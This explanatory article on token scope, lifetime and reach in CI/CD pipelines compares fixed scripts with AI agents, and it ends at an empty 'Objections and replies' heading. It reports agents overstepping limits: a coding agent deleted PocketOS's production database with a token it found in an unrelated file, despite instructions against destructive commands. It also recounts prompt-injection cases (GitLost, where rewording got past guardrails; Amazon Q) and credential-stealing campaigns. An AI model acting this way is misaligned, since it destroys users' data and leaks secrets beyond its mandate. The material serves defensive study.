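# Credential scope and leakage risk for autonomous agents in software pipelines

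## Access tokens, build pipelines and AI agents

Most software projects keep their code in a shared repository and use a pipeline to build, test and release it. A pipeline (CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery) is automation that starts when someone changes the code or writes on the project's discussion pages. It needs access to the repository, the public registries from which users download packages, and the cloud accounts where the software runs, and it gets that access by presenting access tokens. An access token is a string that grants access to whoever presents it, without further proof of identity, so anyone who finds a leaked token can use it to get the same access it gave the pipeline.

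Pipelines have historically run commands that a project's maintainers wrote in advance. Some now also run AI agents, in which a language model decides during the job which tools to call and with what arguments. Both kinds of job hold tokens, and the potential damage depends on what a token permits, how long it stays valid, and whether people wrote the commands beforehand or a model chooses them as the job runs.

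GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code-hosting company GitHub, is one of the most widely used of these systems. According to GitHub figures cited in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026), its daily load was roughly 23 million jobs at the start of 2024. Since GitHub rebuilt the service, that number has tripled to 71 million. Public and open-source projects alone used 11.5 billion minutes of it in 2025.

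### One change, from proposal to release

Suppose a volunteer finds a bug in an open-source library on GitHub. She does not have permission to change the project's repository, so she fixes the bug in her own copy, called a fork, and opens a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers merge her change. Opening the pull request is an event, so GitHub checks the project's workflow files. Each is a plain text file that lists the events that start a job and the job's steps. GitHub finds one that requires tests on every pull request.

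GitHub then starts a runner, the machine that executes the job. It is usually a virtual machine that GitHub discards afterwards. The first step copies the code onto the runner, and later steps install the libraries the project depends on and run the tests. Some steps are commands in the workflow file, and others are ready-made components called actions. GitHub's marketplace lists more than 30,000 actions. A job therefore runs a lot of code that the maintainers did not write. This one also runs the volunteer's change, which nobody has reviewed yet.

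A maintainer reads the change and merges it, which starts a different workflow that prepares a release. This job needs secrets, which are passwords, keys and tokens that the maintainers have stored in the project's settings and that GitHub passes to the job when it runs. GitHub blanks out secrets in job logs, but its Security Lab warned in 2021, as Houwing recounts, that this protects little because code in the job can still read the values. It is also hard to give each job only the secrets it needs. GitHub (2026) said in a March security roadmap that secrets belong to a whole repository or organisation, and conceded that this makes them hard to use safely, particularly where several workflows share components and credentials flow between them.

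The release job builds the package and uploads it to a registry such as PyPI, from which Python users install libraries. Other projects' pipelines may then download the new version within minutes, without anyone looking at it.

### The tokens a pipeline holds

A server that receives a token checks that the token is genuine and covers the requested operation, but not who sent it. A person who logs in can confirm the login on a phone, but an unattended job has nobody to do this, so holding the token has to be enough. The original token still works after it is copied, so the pipeline runs as before and its owners may not notice.

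*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study that runs attacks on AI agents in live GitHub workflows, found that the standard step for copying a repository onto the runner also writes the job's token into a configuration file. The token is stored in base64, which anyone can decode, so any program in the job that can read the file can use the token.

A personal access token lets software act through a person's account. The user creates it in the account settings and stores it among the project's secrets. The older, broad form has coarse permissions that apply to every repository the user can access, which may include an employer's. The newer fine-grained form is limited to selected repositories and grants read or write access separately for code, issues and other resources. Either form can be long-lived, remaining valid for months or until someone revokes it.

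A job that works inside a single repository seldom needs a personal access token, because GitHub issues each job its own token, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. According to GitHub, this token covers only the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes. It can last up to six hours on GitHub's own runners. On a project's own machines, a job may run for up to five days, but the token expires after 24 hours, and GitHub suggests a personal access token or some other method for longer jobs. The token's permissions depend partly on the age of the repository. Originally, every workflow's token could read and write almost everything in its repository. In February 2023 GitHub made read-only the default, but only for new repositories and organisations, as Houwing notes, and older ones had to opt in.

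A package registry issues publishing tokens, which let the holder upload new versions of one package or of every package in an account. A publishing token gives no access to GitHub or to source code, but it is dangerous because its holder can put code on the machines of everyone who installs the package.

Pipelines can avoid storing some of these credentials by using OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. On GitHub, the job requests a signed statement that names its repository, workflow and branch, then sends it to a service such as a cloud provider. The maintainers have already registered with the provider which repositories and branches to accept. If the signature is valid and the statement matches that rule, the provider returns a token that expires within minutes or hours. The project then doesn't have to store a permanent key that could leak,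 although code running inside the job can still use the temporary token. GitHub introduced this for cloud deployments in 2021, and PyPI and other registries now accept the same kind of exchange for publishing packages.

### Which events carry secrets

A pull request from a fork can start a job on the project's account. For the `pull_request` event, GitHub runs the workflow file with the contributor's changes included, so if the job had access to the project's secrets, a stranger could add a step that sends them elsewhere. As *Securely using pull_request_target* explains, GitHub therefore gives jobs from forks a read-only token, withholds the other secrets and may hold the run until a maintainer approves it.

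RunsOn, a company that sells runners, notes that a pull request from a branch inside the same repository gets the usual secrets because its author already has write access. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, also works from such branches, but its jobs receive a read-only token and only the secrets set aside for it. In a private repository, an administrator can choose to send secrets to jobs from forks.

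The restriction meant that maintainers' workflows could no longer label or comment on an outsider's pull request. In 2020 GitHub added a second event, `pull_request_target`, to solve this. It responds to the same pull requests but runs the project's own version of the workflow, with access to secrets and a token that can write. That is safe as long as the job runs only the project's own code. However, developers often have the job fetch the fork's code, for instance to test an outsider's change against a private package registry. Fetching the code doesn't execute it, but the next step, building or testing it, runs the outsider's code with access to the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

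Other events raise the same problem. In a public repository the rules come out roughly like this:

| Event | Who can cause it | What the job receives |
|---|---|---|
| `push` | People with write access | Secrets, and a token with the permissions the project sets |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone | A read-only token and no secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone who opens a pull request | Secrets, and a token that can write unless the project limits it |
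| `issue_comment` | Anyone who can comment | Secrets, and a token with the permissions the project sets |
| `workflow_run` | Another workflow, including one that a fork's pull request started | Secrets, and a token with the permissions the project sets |

Two security developers at the Python Software Foundation wrote in November 2026 that dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions had "repeatedly" led to real incidents, according to Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026).

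GitHub tightened these rules during much of 2026. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its checkout step that blocks the common forms of the pwn request, and announced that it would extend the block to older supported versions in July. GitHub (2026) also described policies that let an organisation restrict which people and events can start workflows; by default, everyone with write access can start them. In November, GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set 2 December as the date for blocking the `pull_request_target` event in all public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it, a month later than originally planned. Private and internal repositories keep the old behaviour.

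The Hacker News (2026) reported that the new checkout step does not cover jobs that start from `issue_comment`, or code that a job fetches by other means. The default block applies only to `pull_request_target`. An agent that answers issues or comments starts from other events, so neither change stops a stranger's text from reaching it.

### Fixed automation and agents

A job that labels new issues shows the difference between fixed automation and an agent. In the fixed version, a maintainer writes a script that looks for the word "crash" in the title of each new issue and adds the label "bug" if the word is there. The author of an issue can influence whether the label appears and nothing else, provided that the script handles the title purely as data. (The proviso matters: some workflows paste titles or branch names straight into a command, and a well-chosen title then becomes part of the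 command.)

In the agent version, the job gives a language model the text of the issue and brief instructions to identify the kind of problem, look for duplicates, label the issue and reply. The job also supplies tools, which might include a search over old issues, access to the source files, a way to post comments and a command line. The model reads the issue and chooses which steps to take, without a sequence written by a maintainer. It may only add a label to one issue, then run a dozen searches, run a test and write a long reply for the next.

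Besides triage, agents in pipelines review pull requests, repair failing tests and keep documentation up to date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each supply a ready-made GitHub component for this work. GitHub opened a public preview of its own system, Agentic Workflows, in June (GitHub, 2026). Maintainers describe the task in ordinary language, and the tool turns the description into a standard workflow file. It became generally available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026). Agents there have read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions carry out any writing. These protections do not extend to write permissions that a maintainer grants directly, or to custom jobs (InfoQ, *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls*,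 2026).

The best available count of pipeline agents comes from a September 2026 search of code on GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. One project may have several of these files, and another may have copied one from a template and never run it. The search also provides little information about private repositories, where many companies keep their code. The practice is common, but the counts do not measure how many of these agents hold tokens worth stealing, or how many will respond to a stranger.

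More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual Octoverse report as summarised in The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*. This figure doesn't show how many agents have access to a pipeline's secrets, because an agent can draft code on a developer's laptop without touching them.

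### Authority and its misuse

Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer formulated in the 1970s, every program and user should have only the privileges their task requires. For example, a job that labels issues should be able to write to issues but not to code. In practice, programs rarely have only the minimum, because it is hard to predict everything they will need, and because people complain sooner about a job that fails for lack of permission than about one that has too many permissions.

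Most systems grant access through ambient authority. A program names a file and an operation, and the system checks whether the program may perform that operation on the file. The request doesn't show on whose behalf the program is acting. Pipeline tokens usually work the same way. A request that carries the job's token succeeds if the token allows it, whether it was prompted by a maintainer or by a stranger's comment.

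This arrangement leads to the confused deputy problem, which Norman Hardy described in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a commercial computer that many customers shared. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the debugging output file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the compiler overwrote the billing records without anyone stealing a password or breaking into the system.

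Prompt injection exploits the same weakness in language models. An attacker places instructions in content that a model processes, and the model follows them as if its operator had given them. For example, an attacker might file an issue that describes a bug and then add an instruction to post the contents of a certain file. The agent has to read the issue to do its work, and no dependable barrier separates the operator's instructions from the attacker's text, because the model receives both as language. If the model complies, it acts with the permissions of its job, as the compiler did. For each of four AI providers, Isbarov and colleagues got at least one serious attack of this kind to work against the workflows they tested.

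## Scope, lifetime and reach of a token

When an agent follows an attacker's instructions, the permissions of its job limit the harm it can do. Similarly, a token's scope, lifetime and reach limit the harm a thief can do by copying it and using it elsewhere. Scope is the operations a token permits and the resources on which it permits them, such as reading issues in one repository or changing code in forty. Lifetime is the time from the token's issue until it expires or someone revokes it. Reach is everything the holder can get to with the token, including through other credentials the holder finds or creates with it.

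A token's scope, lifetime and reach do not determine one another. A PyPI token that can publish only one package may stay valid for years, while an administrator's session in a cloud account may cover every server and database a company owns but expire within the hour. Reach depends heavily on the systems connected to what the token can access. For example, two tokens may each allow changes to the code in one repository for one hour. If one repository contains a user manual and the other's pipeline deploys a bank's website, the second token is far more dangerous, even though both have the same permissions and lifetime.

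GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, compared three flaws in AI coding tools and concluded that the reach of the agent's access decided how serious each one was. In one case, researchers at Noma Labs used a public issue to make an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows publish a file from a private repository. The agent used read access it already had, and nobody stole a token. Three hand-picked cases are weak evidence, but the conclusion also follows from ambient authority.

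### Counting repository-days

A rough score for a token's combined scope and lifetime is the number of repositories it can write to multiplied by the number of days it stays valid. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Token | Repositories it can write to | Lifetime | Repository-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and long-lived | 40 | 365 days | 14,600 |
| Narrow and long-lived | 1 | 365 days | 365 |
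| Broad and brief | 40 | 1 hour | about 1.7 |
| Narrow and brief | 1 | 1 hour | about 0.04 |

The highest score is about 350,000 times the lowest. The ranking helps a team decide which token to replace first, but it doesn't mean that leaking the top token would do 350,000 times the damage, because attackers work quickly. If a thief needs ten minutes to copy everything of value from 40 repositories, a token with an hour left works as well as one with a year left, so the extra days add little once the token is stolen. Access to 40 repositories instead of one does increase the damage, because the thief can copy from all of them in the same ten minutes.

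Real attacks can be faster still. *WFX Phantom*, a report by the security company StepSecurity on a November 2026 campaign, describes bursts in which the attacker opened pull requests from four to seven unrelated accounts within one or two seconds. After planting malicious code in a repository, the attacker usually removed the traces within a minute.

Extra days of validity matter more before anyone finds the token, because a copy may sit in an old log or a criminal's collection for months and is useful only if it still works when somebody tries it. On 15 September 2026, the security company Wiz began tracking a campaign it named Gheist. The campaign's stolen tokens came partly from the March compromise of the security scanner Trivy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. Some of them had apparently stayed valid for about six months.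 Tokens that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, however broad their scope.

The score also treats every repository as equally valuable and does not account for reach. An hour is long enough for an attacker to create a new key that lasts for years, so a theft that scores only 0.04 repository-days can still lead to long-term access.

### Intended and enforced scope

People usually create a token for a particular task, such as letting a build service download code, but the server checks only the token's permissions. Anyone who steals the token can use all of those permissions, including any that the task didn't need. The permissions may be broader than the task requires because the provider offered no narrower option, a problem that GitHub's fine-grained tokens reduce.

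This gap contributed to an incident at Amazon in July 2025. Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. An anonymous person added an instruction to the extension's repository for the assistant to wipe the user's system and delete files and cloud resources. Amazon published the change in version 1.84 on 17 July, and that version stayed available until 19 July. In its postmortem, as quoted in TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security*, Amazon blamed an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the configuration of CodeBuild, its build service.

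A build service generally needs to read source code and perhaps report whether the build succeeded. This token also gave the attacker access to the repository's release process, which let them send text to an AI assistant on other people's computers. Amazon said a syntax error would have kept the command from running. A person claiming to have written the command said they had disabled it deliberately and only wanted to expose Amazon's weak security.

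Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the security company Chainguard, told TechTarget that the case showed the importance of short-lived credentials, protected branches and signed changes. A shorter lifetime would have helped if the token had expired before the attacker obtained it. While the token worked, its excessive scope would still have allowed the same attack.

Users can also grant wide permissions without creating a token themselves. The hosting company Fly.io has a GitHub app that developers connect to their accounts, and GitHub then issues tokens that let the app act as the user. The app's permissions include write access to repository contents, workflow runs and pull requests, which is enough to plant malicious code. StepSecurity found 173 pull requests from 19 accounts in which an attacker had used such tokens. It had not established how the attacker got the tokens and had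 no evidence of a breach at Fly.io.

### How wfx-loot got from code to secrets

Those 173 pull requests were a small part of the November 2026 campaign, which the security company Aikido named wfx-loot. The attacker had valid tokens for thousands of GitHub accounts and did not need to exploit a flaw in GitHub. In each repository, the attacker first opened a harmless-looking pull request to test whether the token could write there. If the permissions and the repository's setup allowed it, the attacker added a script of about 1,500 lines to something the pipeline would run. After the pipeline started the script, the attacker withdrew the change and deleted the record of the run.

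The pipeline extended the attacker's reach beyond the token's scope. GitHub doesn't reveal a secret's value after it is saved, so an attacker can't look the secret up with a token that can write code. But code written with the token can run in a job that receives secrets, so permission to change code often includes access to every secret that the repository's workflows use. Restricting who can edit workflow files only partly prevents this, because StepSecurity also found the stealer in ordinary shell scripts that existing workflows already ran. GitHub describes attackers using stolen personal access tokens in the same way, and warns that they can also do this with a hijacked account or login session.

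Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* gives the figures from Aikido's original account of the campaign, *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*: 4,837 compromised accounts and test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, or about 13 repositories per account. Of those pull requests, 10,431 went to repositories that the account did not own but could write to as a collaborator or organisation member. A project can thus lose its secrets through a contributor's token that the project's owners never issued and may not know about.

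The affected accounts included those of people with access to repositories of the US General Services Administration and the French government's beta.gouv.fr, according to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*. Aikido cautioned that this access doesn't mean the stealer ran there.

Estimates of the damage vary because researchers counted different stages of the attack:

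| Stage | Count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tested write access | 61,764 repositories, later about 66,500 pull requests | Aikido; later figure from Cybernews |
| Attacker added malicious code | 8,093 repositories by early 12 November | SafeDep |
| Stealer ran and sent secrets out | At least 1,806 repositories, later about 1,970 confirmed cases | Aikido |

*Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives Aikido's figure of 1,806 and the count by SafeDep, another security company. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* gives an intermediate figure of 1,835. Reports of "tens of thousands" of victims therefore refer mostly to repositories that the attacker tested. The lower figures are probably undercounts, though, because SafeDep checked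 only the main branches of public projects, outsiders can't see private repositories, and the attacker deleted the logs.

Each successful run could yield many credentials. The script looked for the job's own tokens, cloud keys, publishing tokens and keys for AI services, and it also copied the source code. When GitGuardian analyzed an earlier campaign, Shai-Hulud 2, it found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 infected machines, an average of almost five per machine. Of those machines, 59% were pipeline runners.

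The attack also reached some projects' users. Automatic publishing put the wfx-loot script into a package on Packagist, a registry for PHP, and Aikido advises treating any machine that installed it as compromised. Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (May 2026) describes a longer chain, which led from one developer's leaked GitHub credential through a poisoned editor extension to the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's own private repositories.

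The platform's rules can change a token's reach without changing its scope. The Gheist attackers used stolen tokens to find every repository they could open and plant a workflow that exposed its secrets. Wiz recovered more than 13,500 of the branches they created, from over 850 accounts. Since 28 July, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them, and every public Gheist run that Wiz examined was still awaiting approval. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that the hold doesn't cover private repositories, where the attackers' workflows did run.

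Hours after the attackers went through one organisation's private repositories, someone used the organisation's cloud credentials to list the contents of its secret store at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Wiz does not say how they got those credentials, so the link to the stolen GitHub tokens is plausible but unproven.

GitHub's hold evidently did not stop wfx-loot in November, since the confirmed thefts were from public repositories. One possible reason is that Gheist added new workflows on new branches, while wfx-loot mostly altered existing ones. SafeDep counted 7,309 such alterations, which may have been harder to tell apart from a maintainer's ordinary edits.

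A token's reach limits the damage a thief can do, but the actual damage also depends on what the thief wants, and attackers don't always use all the access they have. GitGuardian found that a thief had taken a token that could publish new versions of FastUUID, a Python library, in a 2025 campaign that also planted workflows to steal secrets. No malicious version appeared. PyPI (2025) found no compromised accounts on its service and invalidated the affected projects' tokens. Similarly, at least 50 of the users compromised in wfx-loot appear to publish packages, but Aikido believes the attacker was mainly interested in pipeline secrets.

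### Access that survives rotation

The usual response to a leak is rotation, which means replacing the credential and revoking the old one. Revocation ends access through the old credential, but a thief may already have used it to set up another way in. The wfx-loot script attempted this in the victims' cloud accounts.

Creating new keys is the simplest method. If a stolen credential has permission to create AWS access keys, the attacker can make a long-lived key. The new key is a separate credential, so it still works after the victim revokes the original.

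The script also rewrote an AWS role's trust policy to accept any AWS account. A role is a set of permissions that approved people or programs can take on temporarily, and its trust policy lists who is approved. After the change, the attacker could take on the role from an outside account and receive fresh temporary credentials each time. Rotating the victim's secrets does not stop this, because the attacker no longer needs any of them.

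The script abused OpenID Connect on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, by adding its own registration alongside the maintainers' own. This allowed workflows in the compromised repository to sign in without a stored password. Help Net Security notes that this works even after the victim has rotated every token. The attacker would still need a way to run a workflow in that repository, but another collaborator's stolen token could provide one.

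Short-lived tokens only partly protect against these changes. The script collected temporary identity tokens from running jobs and could exchange them for cloud sessions. An hour-long session is ample time for an attacker to create a key or edit a trust policy, and the change remains after the session ends.

The permissions of the stolen cloud identity matter more here. Clubic's *GitHub : près de 5 000 comptes piratés* notes that the script could create permanent credentials only where those permissions allowed it. An identity that can only upload files to one storage area can't create keys or change who may use a role. The campaign's published totals count repositories rather than cloud accounts, so they don't show how often the attacker gained lasting access. Victims therefore have to check every cloud account connected to the affected workflows, remove any new keys, reverse any changes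 to trust settings, and rotate the stolen secrets.

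## Fixed commands compared with tools chosen at runtime

The wfx-loot attacker copied credentials out of pipelines and used them elsewhere, which is theft. A token can also do harm without leaving the pipeline, when an outsider leads the job that holds it into a harmful action or the job makes a mistake. This is misuse in place. The argument that an agent makes a token more dangerous than a script does rests mainly on misuse in place, and it runs as follows:

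1. After a theft, the damage depends on the token's scope and its exposure window, which is the time from the leak until the token expires or someone revokes it. It does not depend on the job the token came from.
2. In misuse in place, fixed automation that nobody has tampered with can do only what its commands do.
3. An agent can do whatever its token, tools and network access jointly permit.
4. So an agent can turn permissions that a script never used into actions.

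Servers don't check who presents a token, so a thief can do the same things with a token stolen from a labelling script as with one stolen from an agent, if both have the same scope. Maintainers often give an agent a broader token because they want it to handle more kinds of work. A thief can do more damage with the broader token, but only because of its scope.

On the second premise, ByteByteGo's *The Security Architecture of GitHub Agentic Workflow* states that a traditional pipeline step either does what its developers coded or fails. Scripts can still do harm. One that deletes old backups will delete recent ones if somebody enters the wrong date. But a maintainer can read the commands beforehand and work out the worst they could do. An attacker who controls every word of an issue can make the labelling script described earlier apply the wrong label. The script's token may also allow changes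 to the project's code, but the script contains no command that changes it.

GitHub assumes the third premise when designing its own agents. Its *Security Architecture* allows for an attacker who takes over a component and makes it do anything its privileges permit. The word "jointly" in the premise matters because an agent with permission to delete a repository can't do so without a tool for sending the request. But a command line is a single tool that can send almost any request the network allows.

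*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority more exactly as the set of operations it can cause the system to perform, each paired with a resource, such as "write" with "the contents of this repository". The set includes operations the agent can cause directly and those it can cause through any credential or tool server in its reach.

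Let P be the operations the token permits, C the operations the script's commands can perform, and T the operations the agent's tools and network access make possible. The script can perform the operations in both P and C (P ∩ C), and the agent can perform those in both P and T (P ∩ T). Replacing the script with the agent therefore adds every operation in both P and T but not in C.

This addition is often large, because most jobs have permissions they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows that found 99.8% over-privileged. They also describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older, broad type of personal access token. The token gives the assistant access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues.

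GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that all the steps of a job on an ordinary runner share one environment. GitHub considers this an advantage for fixed automation, because the steps work together easily and run fast, but warns that with an untrusted agent it can greatly increase the damage if something goes wrong.

### Expected loss from one token

The argument can be turned into a rough estimate of the loss to expect from a token over a year:

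**Expected loss = (chance of theft × damage from theft) + (chance of misuse in place × damage from misuse in place)**

If a manipulated agent sends its token to an attacker, who then uses it elsewhere, the loss counts as theft.

Replacing a script with an agent that uses the same token doesn't change the damage a thief could do with that token. Theft may become more likely, because an agent that can read files and post text can also reveal the token. Misuse in place becomes more likely, because a stranger can try to influence the agent through anything it reads, and the agent can also make mistakes. The damage from misuse in place changes most, because a script can do only what its commands allow, while an agent can do almost anything the token permits.

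Suppose a project has a long-lived token that grants write access to the issues and code of one repository. The maintainers first use it for a labelling script and later for a triage agent with command-line access. The table also shows both jobs with a token that grants write access only to issues. All the numbers are invented.

| Job and token | Chance of theft | Damage from theft | Chance of misuse in place | Damage from misuse in place | Expected loss per year |
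|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script, issues and code | 1% | $200,000 | 5% | $500 | $2,025 |
| Agent, issues and code | 2% | $200,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $14,000 |
| Script, issues only | 1% | $5,000 | 5% | $500 | $75 |
| Agent, issues only | 2% | $5,000 | 10% | $5,000 | $600 |

With the broad token, the agent's expected loss is about seven times the script's. Most of the increase comes from misuse in place, for which the expected loss rises from $25 to $10,000. The expected loss from theft rises from $2,000 to $4,000. An incident of misuse in place does less damage than a theft in this example because the misuse stops when the job ends, whereas a thief can keep using the token until it is no longer valid.

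The agent with the narrow token has a lower expected loss than the script with the broad one. A team that keeps its script but never reduces the script's permissions may therefore be worse off than one that runs an agent with few permissions. The script is still safer than the agent when both have the same token.

Real figures for the two probabilities are not available, and they would differ greatly between projects. An average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. In the second row, most years would have no loss, but a bad year would cost $100,000 or more.

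### GitLost

GitGuardian's example of excessive reach, a leak from a private repository, is a good test of the argument because nobody stole a token. Sasi Levi's *GitLost*, which Noma Security published on 6 July 2026, describes the workflow. It ran on GitHub's Agentic Workflows and started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

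Levi opened an issue in a public repository, worded as a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. It included a request for the contents of a private repository's README file, the document that introduces a repository. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched both repositories' README files and posted them in a public comment.

A script with the same token could not have done this. If it had read the issue and posted a standard reply, no command would have acted on the attacker's request. The permission to read private repositories would have gone unused, as the fourth step of the argument describes.

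The leak required a token that could read the private repository, a tool that fetched files from it, and a way to publish the result over the network. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent's reading tools cover the current repository and public ones by default. Maintainers have to add a personal access token or a GitHub App, an integration with its own permissions, before the agent can read other private repositories. The workflow in Levi's test presumably had one of these, so an agent with the default credential would not have leaked the file.

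An organisation may have a good reason to add that access, such as letting the agent look for the cause of a bug in a private library. The maintainers then have to decide whether the same agent should read text from strangers and reply in public.

GitHub made agents read-only by default, ran them in an isolated container behind a firewall, and checked their outputs. Read-only access doesn't prevent an agent from leaking something it is allowed to read, and a firewall that blocks unknown servers doesn't stop it from publishing the file on GitHub itself. Levi reports that guardrails against this kind of disclosure stopped some attempts, but that a small change of wording got past them.

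Measures against token theft, such as revocation and shorter lifetimes, would not have helped, because the attacker never had the token and the workflow has a working credential whenever it runs. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports Noma's view that no code change can fix the flaw. Noma suggested adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not done so when the article appeared.

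Levi's test was a proof of concept, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often anyone tries it. Levi obtained the text of one file through a public comment, while someone who stole the same credential could have copied every private repository it covered, secretly and all at once.

### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can also misuse a token without an attacker. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental firms. The agent was working for a developer rather than in a pipeline, but an agent in a pipeline could use a token in the same way.

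The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he said the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before release, when it encountered mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production data and the latest backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

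Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the agent had found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane said he had not known it could also delete volumes.

Railway confirms the main points in a post on its blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. According to the post, the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine that covered the whole account, the broadest of the four kinds of access Railway offers. Railway's server accepted the request as it would have accepted one from a pipeline job.

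The token had allowed volume deletion since its creation, but a script for managing domains would have had no command that used this permission. The agent, using the same token, exercised the permission within seconds of deciding that a deletion might solve its problem.

The case also shows that the third premise is too narrow if "its token" means only the token someone gave the agent for the task, because nobody had given the agent this one. The definition from Parkinson and colleagues is better here because it includes any credential within the agent's reach. A maintainer who checks only the permissions in an agent's configuration can miss a more powerful token in a file on the same machine.

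A narrower token might not have saved the database. Abdelwahab describes tokens that cover one workspace, or one project and environment within it. These scopes limit where a token works, but a token for managing production domains might still have needed access to the production environment. Of the four options, he describes only the sign-in method for third-party apps as having granular permissions.

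When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. News reports called this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since a model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. More significantly, by Crane's account, the agent already had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but those instructions didn't change what the token allowed.

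The permanent damage was much smaller than the first reports suggested. Crane initially said the newest usable backup was three months old. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway now delays deletions requested through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions on its website. The damage from misuse in place therefore depends partly on whether the service can undo the action, but nobody can undo a disclosure like GitLost in the same way.

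A pipeline agent usually has less supervision than the one at PocketOS. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, divides coding agents into six levels of autonomy (L0 to L5). At L3, a person supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps. At L4, the agent works without such approvals and a person reviews only the result, so a mistake can reach shared systems before anyone checks it. An agent that starts by itself when a stranger opens an issue generally works at L4. Supervision helps only if the person has to approve the action beforehand, because nine seconds is too short to notice a deletion and stop it.

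### Agents that start more privileged workflows

An agent can also act through other jobs that have credentials it lacks. Suppose an agent can read code and start workflows but has no access to the production servers. If one of those workflows deploys the software using production credentials, the agent can cause a deployment without ever seeing the credentials.

Hardik Goel calls this privilege amplification in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026). In his example, an agent processes a pull request, follows malicious instructions in the code's comments and starts a workflow that deploys to production without proper approval. As in the confused deputy problem, every system works as its designers intended, and the deployment workflow takes the compiler's place.

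How much authority the agent gains depends on how much of the second job it controls. If it can only start a deployment of code that people have already approved, the worst it can do is deploy at a bad time. If it can also choose the version, it can deploy an old one with a known flaw. If it can change the code that the workflow runs, it can do almost anything the workflow's credentials allow. The wfx-loot attacker used permission to change code to reach the secrets in this way.

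GitHub says the default token in Agentic Workflows cannot start workflows through its API. If maintainers want the agent's pull requests to start the usual tests, GitHub tells them to add a personal access token or a GitHub App. But the added credential also lets the agent's output start other jobs, some of which may have access to secrets.

GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* describes a pattern in which one workflow starts many others in parallel to work across many repositories. The permissions of an agent in the first workflow may show only that it can start other workflows. To find out what the agent can affect, a maintainer has to follow the chain and include what each later job can do with the input it receives.

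A job with more permissions can also protect a project if its commands are fixed. In the standard arrangement GitHub shows for Agentic Workflows, the agent's job can only read. A second job, which has no permissions, checks the agent's output for malicious content, and a third job, which has permission to write to issues, posts the comment. The agent influences the text of the comment but cannot use the third job's token for anything else, such as closing issues.

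This arrangement limits what the agent can change, but the posted text can still do harm. In GitLost, the maintainers wanted the workflow to post a comment. The harm came from the comment's contents, which fixed commands for posting comments don't control.

Goel tested a small agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, that had a tool for running pipelines. In one scenario, the pipeline's scripts sent secrets to an outside server. Without safeguards, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. This shows that the agent did not reliably inspect a pipeline before starting it. The result is weaker evidence that agents differ from fixed automation, since a scheduled job running the same scripts would have leaked the same secrets.

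### Objections and replies

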